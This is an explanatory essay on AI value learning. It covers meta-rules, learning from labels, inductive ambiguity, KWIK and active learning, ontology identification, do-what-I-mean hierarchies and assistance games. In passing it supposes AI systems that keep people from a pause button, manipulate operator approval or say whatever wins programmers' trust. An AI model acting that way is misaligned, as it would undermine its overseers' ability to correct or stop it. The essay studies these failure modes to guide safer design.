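The ban also counts heavily against wiring up people's pleasure centres, a plan nobody mentioned, because that plan looks good only on the smiles hypothesis. This works only if the system can consider the chosen-lives hypothesis or something close to it. If all its hypotheses are about smiles, it will learn very little from a ban.

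### Nobody has found the rule

A rule may exist, but programmers can't use it unless they can write it. When Yudkowsky wrote the meta-rules page in 2017, nobody had proposed a satisfactory rule, even for the task of making a single strawberry and then stopping.

The complexity of human values is a general reason to expect short hardcoded goals to fail, including those nobody has thought of yet, but no similar argument shows that short meta-rules must fail. It is therefore reasonable to keep looking for a short meta-rule that works, but not to build a powerful system on the assumption that somebody will find one in time.

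In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope disputes how hard the narrow problem is. He thinks getting an AI to duplicate a strawberry isn't all that hard in principle if developers start with an AI that has more general goals and then modify it to aim at strawberries. He points to people, whose values form around several broad goals. If he is right, the strawberry is a misleading test, because one narrow goal could be harder to instil than a broad set of them. But Yudkowsky's complaint was that nobody had a rule they could write out and trust beforehand, and Pope describes a way to train the AI without supplying such a rule.

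Large language models prompted a more direct challenge. If a model can identify good outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person, perhaps developers can use its answers as the value function. But even if those answers are reliable, they might not stay reliable when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest.

### The regress of meta-rules

M is hardcoded too, so if it is wrong, the designers have made their old mistake one level up. They could have the system learn M from further data, D₂, using a higher rule:

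M = M₂(D₂)

Then somebody has to write M₂. However many levels the designers add, the program has a finite length and the rule at the top is fixed.

Every meta design still has a fixed rule one level up, but that rule may be easier to get right than a description of good outcomes. A dictionary editor would have to write hundreds of thousands of entries to define every word in English, but the instruction "find out how speakers use the word" is one line and applies to any word. The instruction leaves some hard decisions, such as which speakers count and what to do about their mistakes, but there are far fewer of these to check than there are definitions.

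An extra level helps if people can answer the new question better than the old one. Hardly anyone could write a rule for inferring wishes from behaviour, but many people could look at particular inferences and mark the bad ones. A smoker, for example, might point out that buying cigarettes every day doesn't mean she wants to go on smoking. Marks like hers would make up D₂, and the system could search for the M that fits them best.

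However, each level needs its own data, and the people who supply it make mistakes. If the data at each of three levels have an independent 90% chance of being good enough, the whole arrangement has only about a 73% chance (0.9³) of working, even with a flawless rule at the top. Errors also spread to lower levels. If M₂ treats every angry correction as accurate, it distorts M, which then distorts every value it extracts.

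Some questions are no easier to answer at the meta level. A designer who can't decide whether people's choices, statements or regrets reveal their values might tell the system to learn which. But she would still have to recognise the right answer when the system offered it, which she couldn't do in the first place. Adding a level is useful when somebody can supply good data for it, but it can't make up for nobody knowing the answer.

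### Whether the distinction changes any decision

The commenter on Arbital's complexity article who thought that irrevocable commitment was the main issue concluded that people aren't ready to commit to a concrete goal, whether human values turn out to be simple or complicated. The only exception the commenter could see was a view on which the aim is to maximise complexity itself. The commenter was "not yet convinced" that any differences between the many ways of being unready mattered for policy.

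A commenter replying in the same Arbital thread considers a "behaviourist genie", an AI that carries out orders without modelling people's minds in detail. If people were unsure only about humanity's best long-term destiny, and had simple, robust ways to tell good results from catastrophic ones when giving the genie simple orders, they could build it, use it for limited jobs and put off the larger question. But the commenter doubts that such orders are so simple, and asks how anyone would get the AI to "just paint all the cars pink" without filling the galaxies with pink cars, or how to safely tell it to pause when somebody hits the pause button.

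The car order is hard to write as a goal. If the AI maximises the number of pink cars, it should build more cars. If it maximises the share of cars that are pink, it can crush the ones that are awkward to paint. If it maximises the probability that every car is pink, it has no reason to stop after the last coat, because it can always check the cars again or guard them against repainting. None of these goals includes the ordinary meaning of "just" that the operator intended.

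The pause button has a similar problem. Pausing delays the painting, so an AI that cares only about painting has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the designers compensate by rewarding the AI for pausing, it has a reason to get the button pressed.

So the distinction affects what to build, even for people who don't intend to settle humanity's future. One way to capture "just" is to have the system model what its operator has in mind, which a behaviourist genie can't do in any depth. Whether designers should let a system model minds depends partly on how well they can state limited goals without it. Arbital lists other decisions that depend on the complexity of value, such as whether to build a "genie" that takes orders or a "sovereign" that acts on its own judgement, and whether to worry more about malicious builders or well-intentioned errors.

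The commenter's main point still stands. The argument for meta solutions does not support committing irrevocably to any goal, even one produced by a meta-rule.

### When "do what I mean" is an empty answer

Bostrom asks what value people should give an AI, assuming they could install any value they liked. Under that assumption, "do what I mean" is an excellent answer and "be nice" is not bad. But the assumption sets aside the difficulty of finding the M that both phrases lack.

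It is more useful to ask what developers should aim for, given their imperfect methods for giving a system its aims. A target can be bad because engineers can't tell from it what to build, or because following it would take abilities the system won't have. A target that is easy to build towards can still have terrible results.

One way to tell whether a proposal is empty is to ask what it rules out. Suppose a user tells an office assistant to delete the old files, and the folder contains an eight-year-old tax return. "Do what the user means" is compatible with both deleting the return and keeping it. "Delete a file only if you predict that the user, after seeing its contents, would agree" is a method that engineers can test, and it can turn out to be wrong, for instance when a tired user would agree to anything.

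Even a well-defined method for working out what someone means may fail because the person has no definite intention. People often think they know what they want but can't put it into words, and sometimes they are wrong. A mayor who orders a system to "make the city fair" may have no view on whether fairness is about income, opportunity or treatment by the police. In that case, even a perfect model of the mayor's mind would not contain the answer. The same problem would arise if someone told a do-what-I-mean system to work out what humanity would want if it were wiser, but had no idea what would count as wiser. In either case, the system would have to ask questions or make the choice itself.

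The objection defeats "do what I mean" when it is only a slogan, but once someone has specified a method, critics have to find where that method goes wrong.

### Strict, flexible and learned moral concepts

Machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave morally, has a similar difficulty with moral words. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan describes a trilemma. Programmers can define moral concepts strictly, let the machine interpret them flexibly, or have it learn them from human behaviour, and he thinks each option goes wrong.

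Arvan considers Kant's principle that one should never treat humanity merely as a means. A strict definition might forbid a machine from physically harming anyone who isn't physically harming somebody else. This is precise enough to program, but philosophers have also read the principle as requiring people's actual consent, their possible consent, or an agreement they would rationally make from an impartial standpoint. Arvan expects any single strict reading to lead to behaviour that most people would reject, because people's own moral concepts aren't strict. His example is the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot at a car crash saves a man instead of a child only because the child was slightly less likely to survive.

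If programmers let the machine choose among interpretations, it may find a loophole. A computer in the same film reinterprets a law against harming people as a duty to protect humanity, and sets out to enslave everyone for their own good. These scenes illustrate the problem but are not evidence of how often it would arise.

Learning from behaviour is the option closest to a meta solution. Arvan worries that a machine that learned from people would steal and murder as they do, and that a more capable machine would do so on a larger scale. This is a good objection to copying what people do. It is weaker against a rule that also uses what people condemn, regret and outlaw, because those data contain a lot of information about theft being wrong. The data also conflict with one another, and M has to weigh them somehow.

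Arvan's own remedy looks a lot like a meta-rule. He argues that people settle what moral terms require by simulating possible pasts and futures, and by negotiating and renegotiating with one another in a six-step process. He proposes that machines do the same, and expects their greater processing power to make them more reliable at it than people, by people's own standards. The programmers would specify the procedure, and the machine would reach its verdicts by following it. But Arvan says the human process depends on motives as well as thinking, and more processing power wouldn't give a machine those motives.

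### How much to leave to the system

The case for leaving as much as possible to the system is what Bostrom calls the "principle of epistemic deference". A superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more accurate than people's on most topics, so people should defer to its opinion whenever feasible.

The principle is about beliefs, and better beliefs don't guarantee good aims. An accountant knows more about a client's finances than the client does, but the client still needs to know whom the accountant is working for. Arbital advises being suspicious of an AI that produces correct moral answers with no apparent source. If ethics has no simple core to discover, the AI has more likely learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

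Epistemic deference could also fail with a well-meaning system. Perhaps there are moral facts, but only a mind built in a particular way can discover or care about them. Dai lists a view of this kind among the plausible positions in metaethics. If it is true, making a system more intelligent won't by itself make it better at ethics, and its designers would need to give it whatever lets people recognise moral facts.

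Bostrom's qualification, "whenever feasible", also excludes a good deal, because nobody yet knows how to turn the most indirect proposals into a program.

Specifying more of an AI's goals directly also gives its designers more control over everyone's future. Bostrom considers what to do if the morally best outcome involved rearranging all matter into some ideal state. People might let the AI do this to the rest of the universe but not to Earth. That exception would be a direct instruction overriding the AI's moral conclusions, and most people would probably be glad of it. But the power to give such instructions would also let a small group impose its own ethics on everyone else, which would be objectionable even if the group happened to be right.

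People's choices, statements and regrets roughly agree in everyday situations, but designers can't count on those situations lasting. Armstrong pointed out in 2018 that people would want a powerful AI to take them out of such situations. For example, a world without absolute poverty would be unlike any that people have lived in. He thinks designers need a better theory of what human values are to resolve the resulting disagreement among choices, statements and regrets, and that they can't resolve it by assessing how rational people are when they judge methods of extracting values.

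Greater intelligence helps with this only once the question is clear. A surveyor can measure a house far better than its owner, but the owner has to say whether she wants the floor area or the volume. Similarly, a superintelligence might predict people's choices and regrets perfectly, but that wouldn't settle which of the two it should serve. Designers can follow Bostrom in leaving the system a huge amount of investigation, but Armstrong is right that they have to decide what it should investigate.

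### Five questions for a meta proposal

A critic of a hardcoded goal can ask which outcome scores highest and whether anyone would want it. A meta proposal has no finished goal to examine until its rule has run, so a critic has to ask about the rule and its data instead. Five such questions follow from the objections above.

Suppose a fleet manager orders a system to paint the cars pink, and the system carries out a plan only if it predicts that she would approve after seeing the whole plan.

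1. What is still fixed by hand? The designers have decided that the manager is the person who counts, how the system presents a plan to her, and what qualifies as approval. Learning doesn't remove such decisions. Arvan discusses GenEth, a program that learns to extend ethical principles to new cases, but ethicists supply the principles it starts from, such as staying in lane and preventing imminent harm in assisted driving.

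2. What data about people does the rule use? If it uses only the manager's past approvals, it learns what she accepted beforehand and nothing about what she complained of afterwards. She might have approved a plan without realising that it would put paint on the headlights.

3. What does the system do where the data leave the answer open? Nothing the manager has said may settle whether to paint a car that she has borrowed, or one with a dog asleep inside. The system could ask her, leave the car alone, or guess from similar cases. Asking takes up her time, and leaving every doubtful car might mean that the job never gets done. Guessing may work well in tests and then go badly wrong in a situation unlike any of them.

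4. Who can alter the data? A prankster could forge the manager's approval, and the system itself could influence her by how it describes a plan. This is a weakness that hardcoded goals don't have. Deceiving or persuading people may help a machine that counts pink cars to get more of them, but it doesn't change what the machine is trying to do. With a meta solution, whoever controls the data can change the goal. Arbital adds that the data can be wrong even when nobody interferes, because people make mistakes, especially about complicated questions.

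5. When does deference end? The manager might change her mind after twelve cars. If her approval was final, the system will carry on painting, and if it is already certain of what she wants, it may not listen to her either. The designers also have to settle who takes over if she leaves, and whether anyone can still correct the system if its model of her was wrong from the start.

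## Learning values from labelled examples and asking about ambiguities

Nobody can write a rule by hand that recognises cats in a video, so programmers train a recogniser on pictures that people have labelled. Soares suggests handling values the same way. People who can't define a good outcome can still point to some good and bad ones, and a system can try to learn the difference. The labelled examples are the data D, and the learning procedure, including its way of asking questions, is the rule M.

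A cat recogniser classifies pictures, which already exist as files. A value learner has to classify outcomes, the states of the world that its actions might lead to, and Soares leaves open even what format a data set of outcomes should have. He assumes a system that already has a causal model of the world and chooses actions by rating their outcomes. His requirements for teaching such a system fit together as a loop:

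1. People rate some outcomes as good or bad, and the system matches each label to a description of that outcome in its world model.
2. From the labels it learns a classifier, a rule that rates every outcome it can describe.
3. It looks for outcomes whose rating the labels leave open.
4. It asks its operators about them.
5. It treats each answer as a new label and revises its ratings.

Step 5 works only if the system accepts correction, but most of the difficulty in learning from labels comes from step 3. Several generalisations can fit the labels equally well but disagree about a new case, which is then called an inductive ambiguity. The labels do not determine which generalisation is right.

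### Four outcomes, four rules

A toy version of Hibbard's smile problem shows how the loop should work. The system describes outcomes by three features: whether the figures smile, whether they have brains, and whether the weather is calm. The operators label four outcomes.

| Outcome | Smiles | Brains | Calm | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheerful picnic on a still day | yes | yes | yes | good |
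| Hungry people queuing for bread on a still day | no | yes | yes | bad |
| Frightened sailors in a storm | no | yes | no | bad |
| Grim statues in a quiet square | no | no | yes | bad |

If the system considers only rules that list the features a good outcome must have, there are eight possible rules, from one that requires nothing to one that requires all three features. Any rule that doesn't require smiles would classify the bread queue as good, which contradicts its label. That leaves four rules, which disagree about outcomes nobody has labelled.

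| Rule: a good outcome needs | Smiling animatronics on a still day | Smiling people on a windy day |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles | good | good |
| Smiles and brains | bad | good |
| Smiles and calm | good | bad |
| All three | bad | bad |

If the operators say the animatronics are bad, that eliminates the first and third rules. The other two rules classify the windy day differently, so if the operators call it good, only "smiles and brains" remains. A system that had picked the shortest rule after the first four labels would have chosen "smiles" and started building animatronics.

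### Unforeseen inductions

Designers may not realise that their labels also fit a second rule. Soares calls this the problem of unforeseen inductions and illustrates it with a well-known story about a program trained to tell photographs of woods with a hidden tank from photographs of empty woods. The program does very well, even on pictures held back from training, but fails on new ones. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on one day and the empty ones on another, in different weather, so the program had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

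The story is a parable, and its details vary between tellings. Soares has the tanks appear on a cloudy day, while Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* has them in sunshine. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a US army network that was supposed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Both that paper and Soares cite a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus.

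There is better evidence that the mistake happens. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier can learn to spot the drain, and then it does worse on untreated patients, for whom detection matters most.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a dataset of restaurant reviews deliberately filtered to keep positive ones that mentioned "ambiance" and negative ones that didn't. A model trained on 4,038 of these examples learned to predict a positive review when the word appeared.

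The pictures held back in the tank story didn't expose the error because they came from the same two days. Soares argues that value learning has the same problem, since designers who leave an important dimension out of the training set will probably leave it out of the tests too. He finds it entirely plausible that somebody would label plenty of happy and suffering people and never think to include a smiling machine labelled as worthless. Most people would find that label too obvious to write down.

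Designers can get more out of each example by recording the reason for its label. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), models that received reasons along with labels did better than the alternatives on clean test data, even when the training data contained strong misleading features. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a program alters a picture to produce a counterexample, which a human teacher can accept or reject. Both methods help when a person can recognise the right reason. In the toy example, "good, because somebody is enjoying the picnic" would have ruled out the animatronics, but the person giving the reason has to think of it.

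### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

An ordinary classifier gives an answer for every case, and Taylor and colleagues note that neural networks are notoriously overconfident in their answers. A Bayesian classifier, which keeps probabilities over its own parameters, could do better in the tank story, but only if someone had included a variable for how much light levels matter. While the classifier was uncertain about that variable, it would be unsure about a bright picture of a tank if it had only seen tanks in the dark.

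Taylor and colleagues give more attention to KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", which Li, Littman and Walsh proposed in 2008. A KWIK learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and classifies a case only if they all agree. Otherwise it outputs the symbol ⊥, meaning "I don't know", and a person supplies the label. The learner then drops the hypotheses that got the case wrong.

If the labels are reliable and one of its N rules is correct, the learner can output ⊥ at most N − 1 times, because each disagreement eliminates at least one rule. With the four rules above, that means three times at most. Three is also what it takes if the correct rule is "all three" and the cases arrive in an unlucky order:

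- Smiling animatronics on a windy day eliminate "smiles".
- Smiling animatronics on a still day eliminate "smiles and calm".
- Smiling people on a windy day eliminate "smiles and brains".

A learner that could choose its own cases would need only the last two. The gap grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty undecided features allow 2^20 rules of this kind, and a learner that can't choose its cases may have to ask 1,048,575 questions if the sequence is unlucky. A learner that can choose needs only 20, because it can test each feature by asking about an outcome that has every feature except that one. Taylor and colleagues report that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite ones.

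The guarantee also requires the correct rule to be in the set. None of the four rules depends on whether the smiling figures chose their situation, so all four rate drugged picnickers on a still day as good. Because the rules agree, the learner does not output ⊥. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) makes a similar point about language models: a sentence may have many valid readings, but a model can act meaningfully only on those its knowledge lets it form.

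Adding more rules makes this failure less likely but means the system must ask more questions. The three features allow eight outcomes, and the operators have labelled four. If the system considers every possible way of rating outcomes, 2^4 = 16 rules fit the labels, and each unlabelled outcome is good under eight of them and bad under the other eight. The system must then ask about all four unlabelled outcomes, because it can infer nothing about them from the labels. A useful set of rules has to be narrow enough for the system to generalise from the labels and still contain the right rule, and nobody knows how to guarantee this for human values.

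Other methods weaken some of these assumptions but have other drawbacks. An "agnostic" version of KWIK can handle some cases in which no hypothesis is correct, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about, say, 95% of the time, which isn't good enough where a single mistake could be disastrous. It also assumes that new cases resemble old ones in a precise statistical sense. An army that knows about the classifier could break that assumption by disguising its tanks.

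Neural networks pose a further difficulty because they normally learn only one rule, often the one that uses the most conspicuous feature. In 2022, Lee and colleagues got a single network to learn several rules by giving it two or more output "heads". Each head had to fit the labels, and training penalised statistical dependence between the heads' predictions on a second, unlabelled set of examples. Requiring the heads to disagree would not have been enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would be relying on the same feature.

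In their running example, a set of pictures shows every cow on grass and every camel on sand. One head can learn the animal and another the background, and a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them. In experiments where the misleading feature coincided perfectly with the labels, their method with 4 labels from the new setting beat two fine-tuning methods with 128. This shows that a network can represent the rival rules without anybody listing them first. But the heads learn to differ only on examples in the unlabelled set, so if it has no cows in deserts, or no smiling machines, training won't make the heads disagree about them.

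### Choosing what to ask

Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which cases people should label. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016), a survey, lists common ways of choosing, such as picking the case on which the current classifier is least certain or the one on which several classifiers disagree most. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a greedy strategy that always picks the label that would eliminate the most unintended rules. Choosing at random can require far more labels. If the rules disagree on only 10 cases in 10,000, a random case has one chance in a thousand of helping to tell them apart.

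A learner can ask few questions and still ask the wrong ones. Arbital gives the example of a tank classifier that has learned to look for brightness and queries the user to find exactly how bright a picture must be. It shows the user fields of random pixels at intermediate levels of brightness. The user, who doesn't know what is being tested, labels each one "not tanks", and the classifier ends up counting only very sunny pictures as tanks. Ten well-chosen questions can locate a cut-off to within a thousandth of the range, which is excellent by the standards of active learning, but they don't test whether brightness is the right concept.

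Arbital suggests several ways for a system to detect that it has learned the wrong concept. It could look for features that the positive examples share but the concept leaves out, such as tank-shaped objects. It could block the concept and see whether it can learn a different one from the same labels. Or it could generate random instances of the concept and check whether they look different from the real examples. This last test would reveal that something is missing from the brightness rule, because a bright grey rectangle satisfies the rule but looks nothing like a photograph of a tank. These are only ideas for algorithms, and each would probably find irrelevant differences as well as important ones.

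Soares describes how such a system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and not ask whether the smiling figures need brains until long after the programmers had lost interest. Suppose a thousand features are undecided, including whether the figures need brains, and the system asks about them in random order. Programmers who give up after 20 questions have only a 2% chance of having heard the one about brains. If they answered the other 999 questions but missed that one, the system would have resolved 99.9% of its ambiguities and might still fill the world with animatronics.

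In the toy example, the standard measures give the two questions the same score, because each question eliminates two of the four rules whatever the answer. Weighting the questions by what is at stake doesn't help if the system takes the stakes from the rules themselves, because "smiles and calm" rates a windy party as just as worthless as "smiles and brains" rates a room of animatronics. To ask about brains first, the system needs prior information that people are unlikely to care that much about wind.

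Probabilities can express that knowledge. A system that gives each rule a probability of one quarter expects to learn one bit from either question, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide. If it instead gives a probability of 0.9 that brains are required and 0.0001 that calm weather is required, it expects to learn about 0.47 bits from asking about brains and about 0.0015 bits from asking about wind. The same formula now ranks the questions sensibly, but the hard part is finding the probabilities.

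Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, since people seem to guess well which differences matter. He adds that a system with a refined model of people may already contain the needed information, though its designers would have to get it to use that information correctly.

### Asking in practice

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested something close to this on a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee across a table. People taught it by demonstration and not by labelling outcomes, but demonstrations leave gaps too. If somebody moves the mug past a laptop at varying distances, the robot can't tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the person was busy keeping the mug upright. In their model, the probability of a movement ξ is proportional to

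exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(ξ) )

where φᵢ measures a feature such as distance to the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ, which is close to zero if either factor is.

The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, compares that variation with what it would expect if the person had been paying attention to them, and names the feature the person most likely neglected. For instance, it might say that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and ask for more demonstrations with that in mind. In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and it could ask for up to five more. When one feature was neglected, the robot's questions led to better results than questions about randomly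 chosen features. When two were neglected, the size of the advantage depended on which two.

Merker and colleagues also tested a small version of the wind problem by adding four irrelevant features, the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. They had GPT-5.2 decide which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task. The robot ignored the rest, and its questions still did at least as well as random ones in every condition. So a language model can supply some of the common sense needed to prioritize brains over wind. The task was familiar, though, and the researchers had written the list of candidate features. If the model wrongly removed a feature, the robot would not ask about it.

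Twelve people then used a real robot arm under three conditions, in which the robot named the neglected feature, showed its current behaviour, or only asked for more demonstrations. The quality of the robot's chosen movements, normalised by the range from the worst to the best available, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.016 when the robot showed its behaviour and by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations.

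This supports asking, but less strongly than it first appears. The gain came only when the learning procedure gave extra weight to the named feature in the new demonstrations. Without the weighting, the result for naming the feature was −0.017, and when all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The weighting is a fair part of the method, because a robot that has asked about the laptop has good reason to assume that the next demonstrations are about the laptop. But the study doesn't test whether the robot can find the right question, because the researchers made sure that it always named the correct feature. People also didn't clearly prefer being told the feature. Five of the twelve chose it, five chose seeing the behaviour and two chose no guidance.

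One commenter on Arbital's tank example thought that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say if shown two ways of classifying a new picture. The remaining problem would then be to make the system want to ask. Another commenter replied that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user wants, can't rely on that knowledge for its most basic inductions. The first commenter agreed that earlier inferences can guide later ones only if designers think hard about how confident they are in the lowest levels.

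In experiments, language models often notice an ambiguity without asking about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also misjudged many clear questions. When asked to answer the same questions, the models rarely sought clarification. The Claude models did so most often, on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them even less likely to ask.

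This is partly because the models were told to answer. The models were also old by 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest, and newer ones may behave differently. But the results fit the first commenter's view that noticing an ambiguity and acting on it are separate problems, and suggest that getting step 3 of Soares's loop to work won't automatically produce step 4.

Developers can train a model to ask clarifying questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes CIGAsk, a training method that rewards the model for how much information its question brings in. It adds a bonus or a penalty depending on whether the model asks and whether the query is labelled "ambiguous". A separate, frozen model measures the information, so the standard doesn't drift as the trained model changes. This method teaches a model to ask about kinds of ambiguity that people have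 already found and labelled, but for values, the ambiguities nobody has found are a greater worry.

Some systems respond to ambiguity without asking questions. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trains a model to give a separate answer for each interpretation. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model expands a vague command to a robot, such as "Stay away", into every reading that would explain a demonstration, and the robot trains on them all. Listing the readings works well for a question like "Who played Annie?", because the user can ignore the answers about the other films. A system that has to act can't carry out several incompatible plans, so somebody would still need to choose between them.

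An operator can choose between rules only if they give different results in some case. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) assumes that developers can train an agent in situations where the intended goal and its substitute lead to different behaviour, and that they can reward it correctly there. If no such situation is available before deployment, the method needs other assumptions. A value learner could instead describe an outcome, such as a room of smiling machines, which is easier than creating it. But people may judge a short description differently from the outcome itself.

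### When the carbon atoms disappear

All of this assumes that the system can find smiles, brains and wind in its own model of the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the things that labels refer to in that model, and of still finding them when the model changes. Soares explains it using the goal of making diamond, which is far simpler than human happiness.

The programmers begin with a model of physics whose basic objects are atoms. They label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds atoms in the system's world model. Later the system discovers nuclear physics, and the basic objects in its new model are protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms. The tool finds no carbon atoms there, so every outcome in the new model gets a score of zero.

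The system doesn't necessarily stop. Suppose it gives the new physics a probability of 0.999999 and keeps one chance in a million for the old one. If D(a) is the amount of diamond that action a would produce in a world with basic carbon atoms, its expected score is

EU(a) = 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × D(a)

The first term is the same for every action, so the second determines what the system does. Its beliefs about the world have improved, and it now almost entirely rejects the old physics. It would still behave as if the old physics were true, because its actions can earn a score only if that theory holds.

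A chemist would say that the carbon atoms are still there, as nuclei with six protons and their electrons. Soares would like a system to work this out itself. It might keep the original observations behind each label, infer what people had labelled, and reattach the labels whenever it finds a better model. He considers this promising but says that formalising it will take new ideas. He suspects that a solution will require a better understanding of world models with several levels, since people rarely think of diamonds, or anything else around them, as collections of atoms.

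Even a successful translation can uncover new ambiguities. A nucleus with six protons may have six neutrons or seven, and both kinds occur in natural diamond. The programmers couldn't have labelled that difference because their atomic model had no neutrons. The system would have to ask whether the heavier kind counts, and this time the operators would probably find it easy to answer. Questions about people could be much harder, because the system would have to find the brains in its new model before it could ask whether a smiling figure must have one to count.

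## Doing what the operator means

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Warren Teitelman wrote DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), a package for the programming language Lisp that guessed what users had meant to type and corrected their errors. AI researchers later borrowed the name for designs that act on a model of what the operator intends rather than on the literal instruction.

If such a system had a good enough model of the operator, it would not have to ask her whether she cares more about brains than wind.

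### Levels of understanding

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks AI systems by how much they know about their users. It mainly concerns systems that show people their plans before carrying out limited tasks. Systems at successive levels would behave differently if told to cure a patient's cancer.

1. A system with no model of human intentions may propose a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient. People have to find and veto every such plan themselves. Even if the order rules out harming the patient, as Soares points out, it still allows the system to steal resources or kidnap people for experiments.
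2. At "Do What You Don't Know I Dislike", the system knows in general what people consider important, including health. It plans to seal any blood vessels it cuts without being told to, so it needs fewer rounds of questions.
3. At "Do What You Know I Understood", it also models what its users believe. If the doctors expect a drug to leave the patient fertile and the system expects the opposite, it reports the difference.
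4. At "Do What I Know I Mean", it has a psychological model that predicts how users behave and what they prefer. After reading a great deal of online writing, it can guess that the user wants the cure because she wants the patient to be healthier.
5. At "Do What I Don't Know I Mean", it notices when more knowledge might change the user's mind. Suppose she orders harsh chemotherapy for a man of 90, not knowing that his tumour grows too slowly to hurt him. Unless people trust the model a lot, Arbital thinks the system should warn her, and not simply do what it thinks she would have ordered.

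One more step leads to extrapolated volition, the idea behind CEV.

Higher levels need less checking but add risks. If the model of the user generates plans that nobody fully supervises, it becomes a very complicated goal system, which is harder to train and more likely to break. According to Arbital, this is less likely if the model only flags problems in plans that another method produced. An accurate psychological model would also make deception easier if something else went wrong, and a sufficiently detailed one might itself be a mind that can suffer.

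### From a model of a person to a goal

Soares outlines how a system that builds a model of the world from its observations could act on its operator's preferences. Its designers would mark one part of the model as the operator, write a rule that extracts her preferences about possible outcomes from that part, and have the system change its ratings of outcomes to match those preferences. In the notation used for meta solutions, the extraction rule is the core of M, and D is everything the system has learned about her.

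This relies more on ontology identification than labels did. An early system might represent the operator as little more than a reward function, and a later one might represent her as cells made of atoms, which arise from quantum fields. The system must identify her in each new model and still be able to tell what she wants.

The extraction rule also has to do more than describe the operator, because a system can have an exact model of her intentions without having the goal of carrying them out.

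### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs reinforcement learning backwards: it starts with a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed this problem formally in 2000. Let π_H be the operator's policy, the rule that determines what she does in each state s. The task is to find a reward function R for which

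E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) | π_H ] ≥ E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) | π ]  for every policy π

Here a_t is the action at time t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In words, no other policy would have earned more of whatever R measures.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell, who want to learn a reward function instead of just copying behaviour because the reward function is often a much more economical description. It can also be useful in new situations. If a road is closed, a system that has learned that a driver wants to arrive quickly and safely can choose another route, while one that copies her movements has learned only the usual one.

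The condition has too many solutions. A reward function that gives every outcome zero satisfies it, since no policy can then beat any other. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem "ill-posed" for this reason and list criteria that researchers have added to choose among the solutions. Many methods also allow for mistakes by assuming that people are "noisily rational":

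P(a | s) ∝ exp( β Q(s, a) )

Q is the total reward an action is expected to lead to, and β measures how consistently the person picks good actions. If β = 1 and two actions differ in Q by 1, she picks the better one about 73% of the time.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in having a robot learn a person's reward function and then maximise it. First, a robot that adopts its owner's reward function as its own will try to get itself coffee in the morning, when it should be getting coffee for her. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as efficiently as possible, but an efficient demonstration is often a poor lesson. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would show it where the spare beans are, even on a day when she didn't need them.

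Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players with the same payoff. The human knows what she wants, represented by θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ. At each step both players act, and both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The best pair of policies maximises

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

The expectation is over both the possible values of θ and chance events. The human's policy can depend on θ, but the robot's can depend only on what it has observed. Like the AI with the sealed envelope, the robot has a fixed objective but must find out what it involves.

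Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human and a robot who make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human, and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

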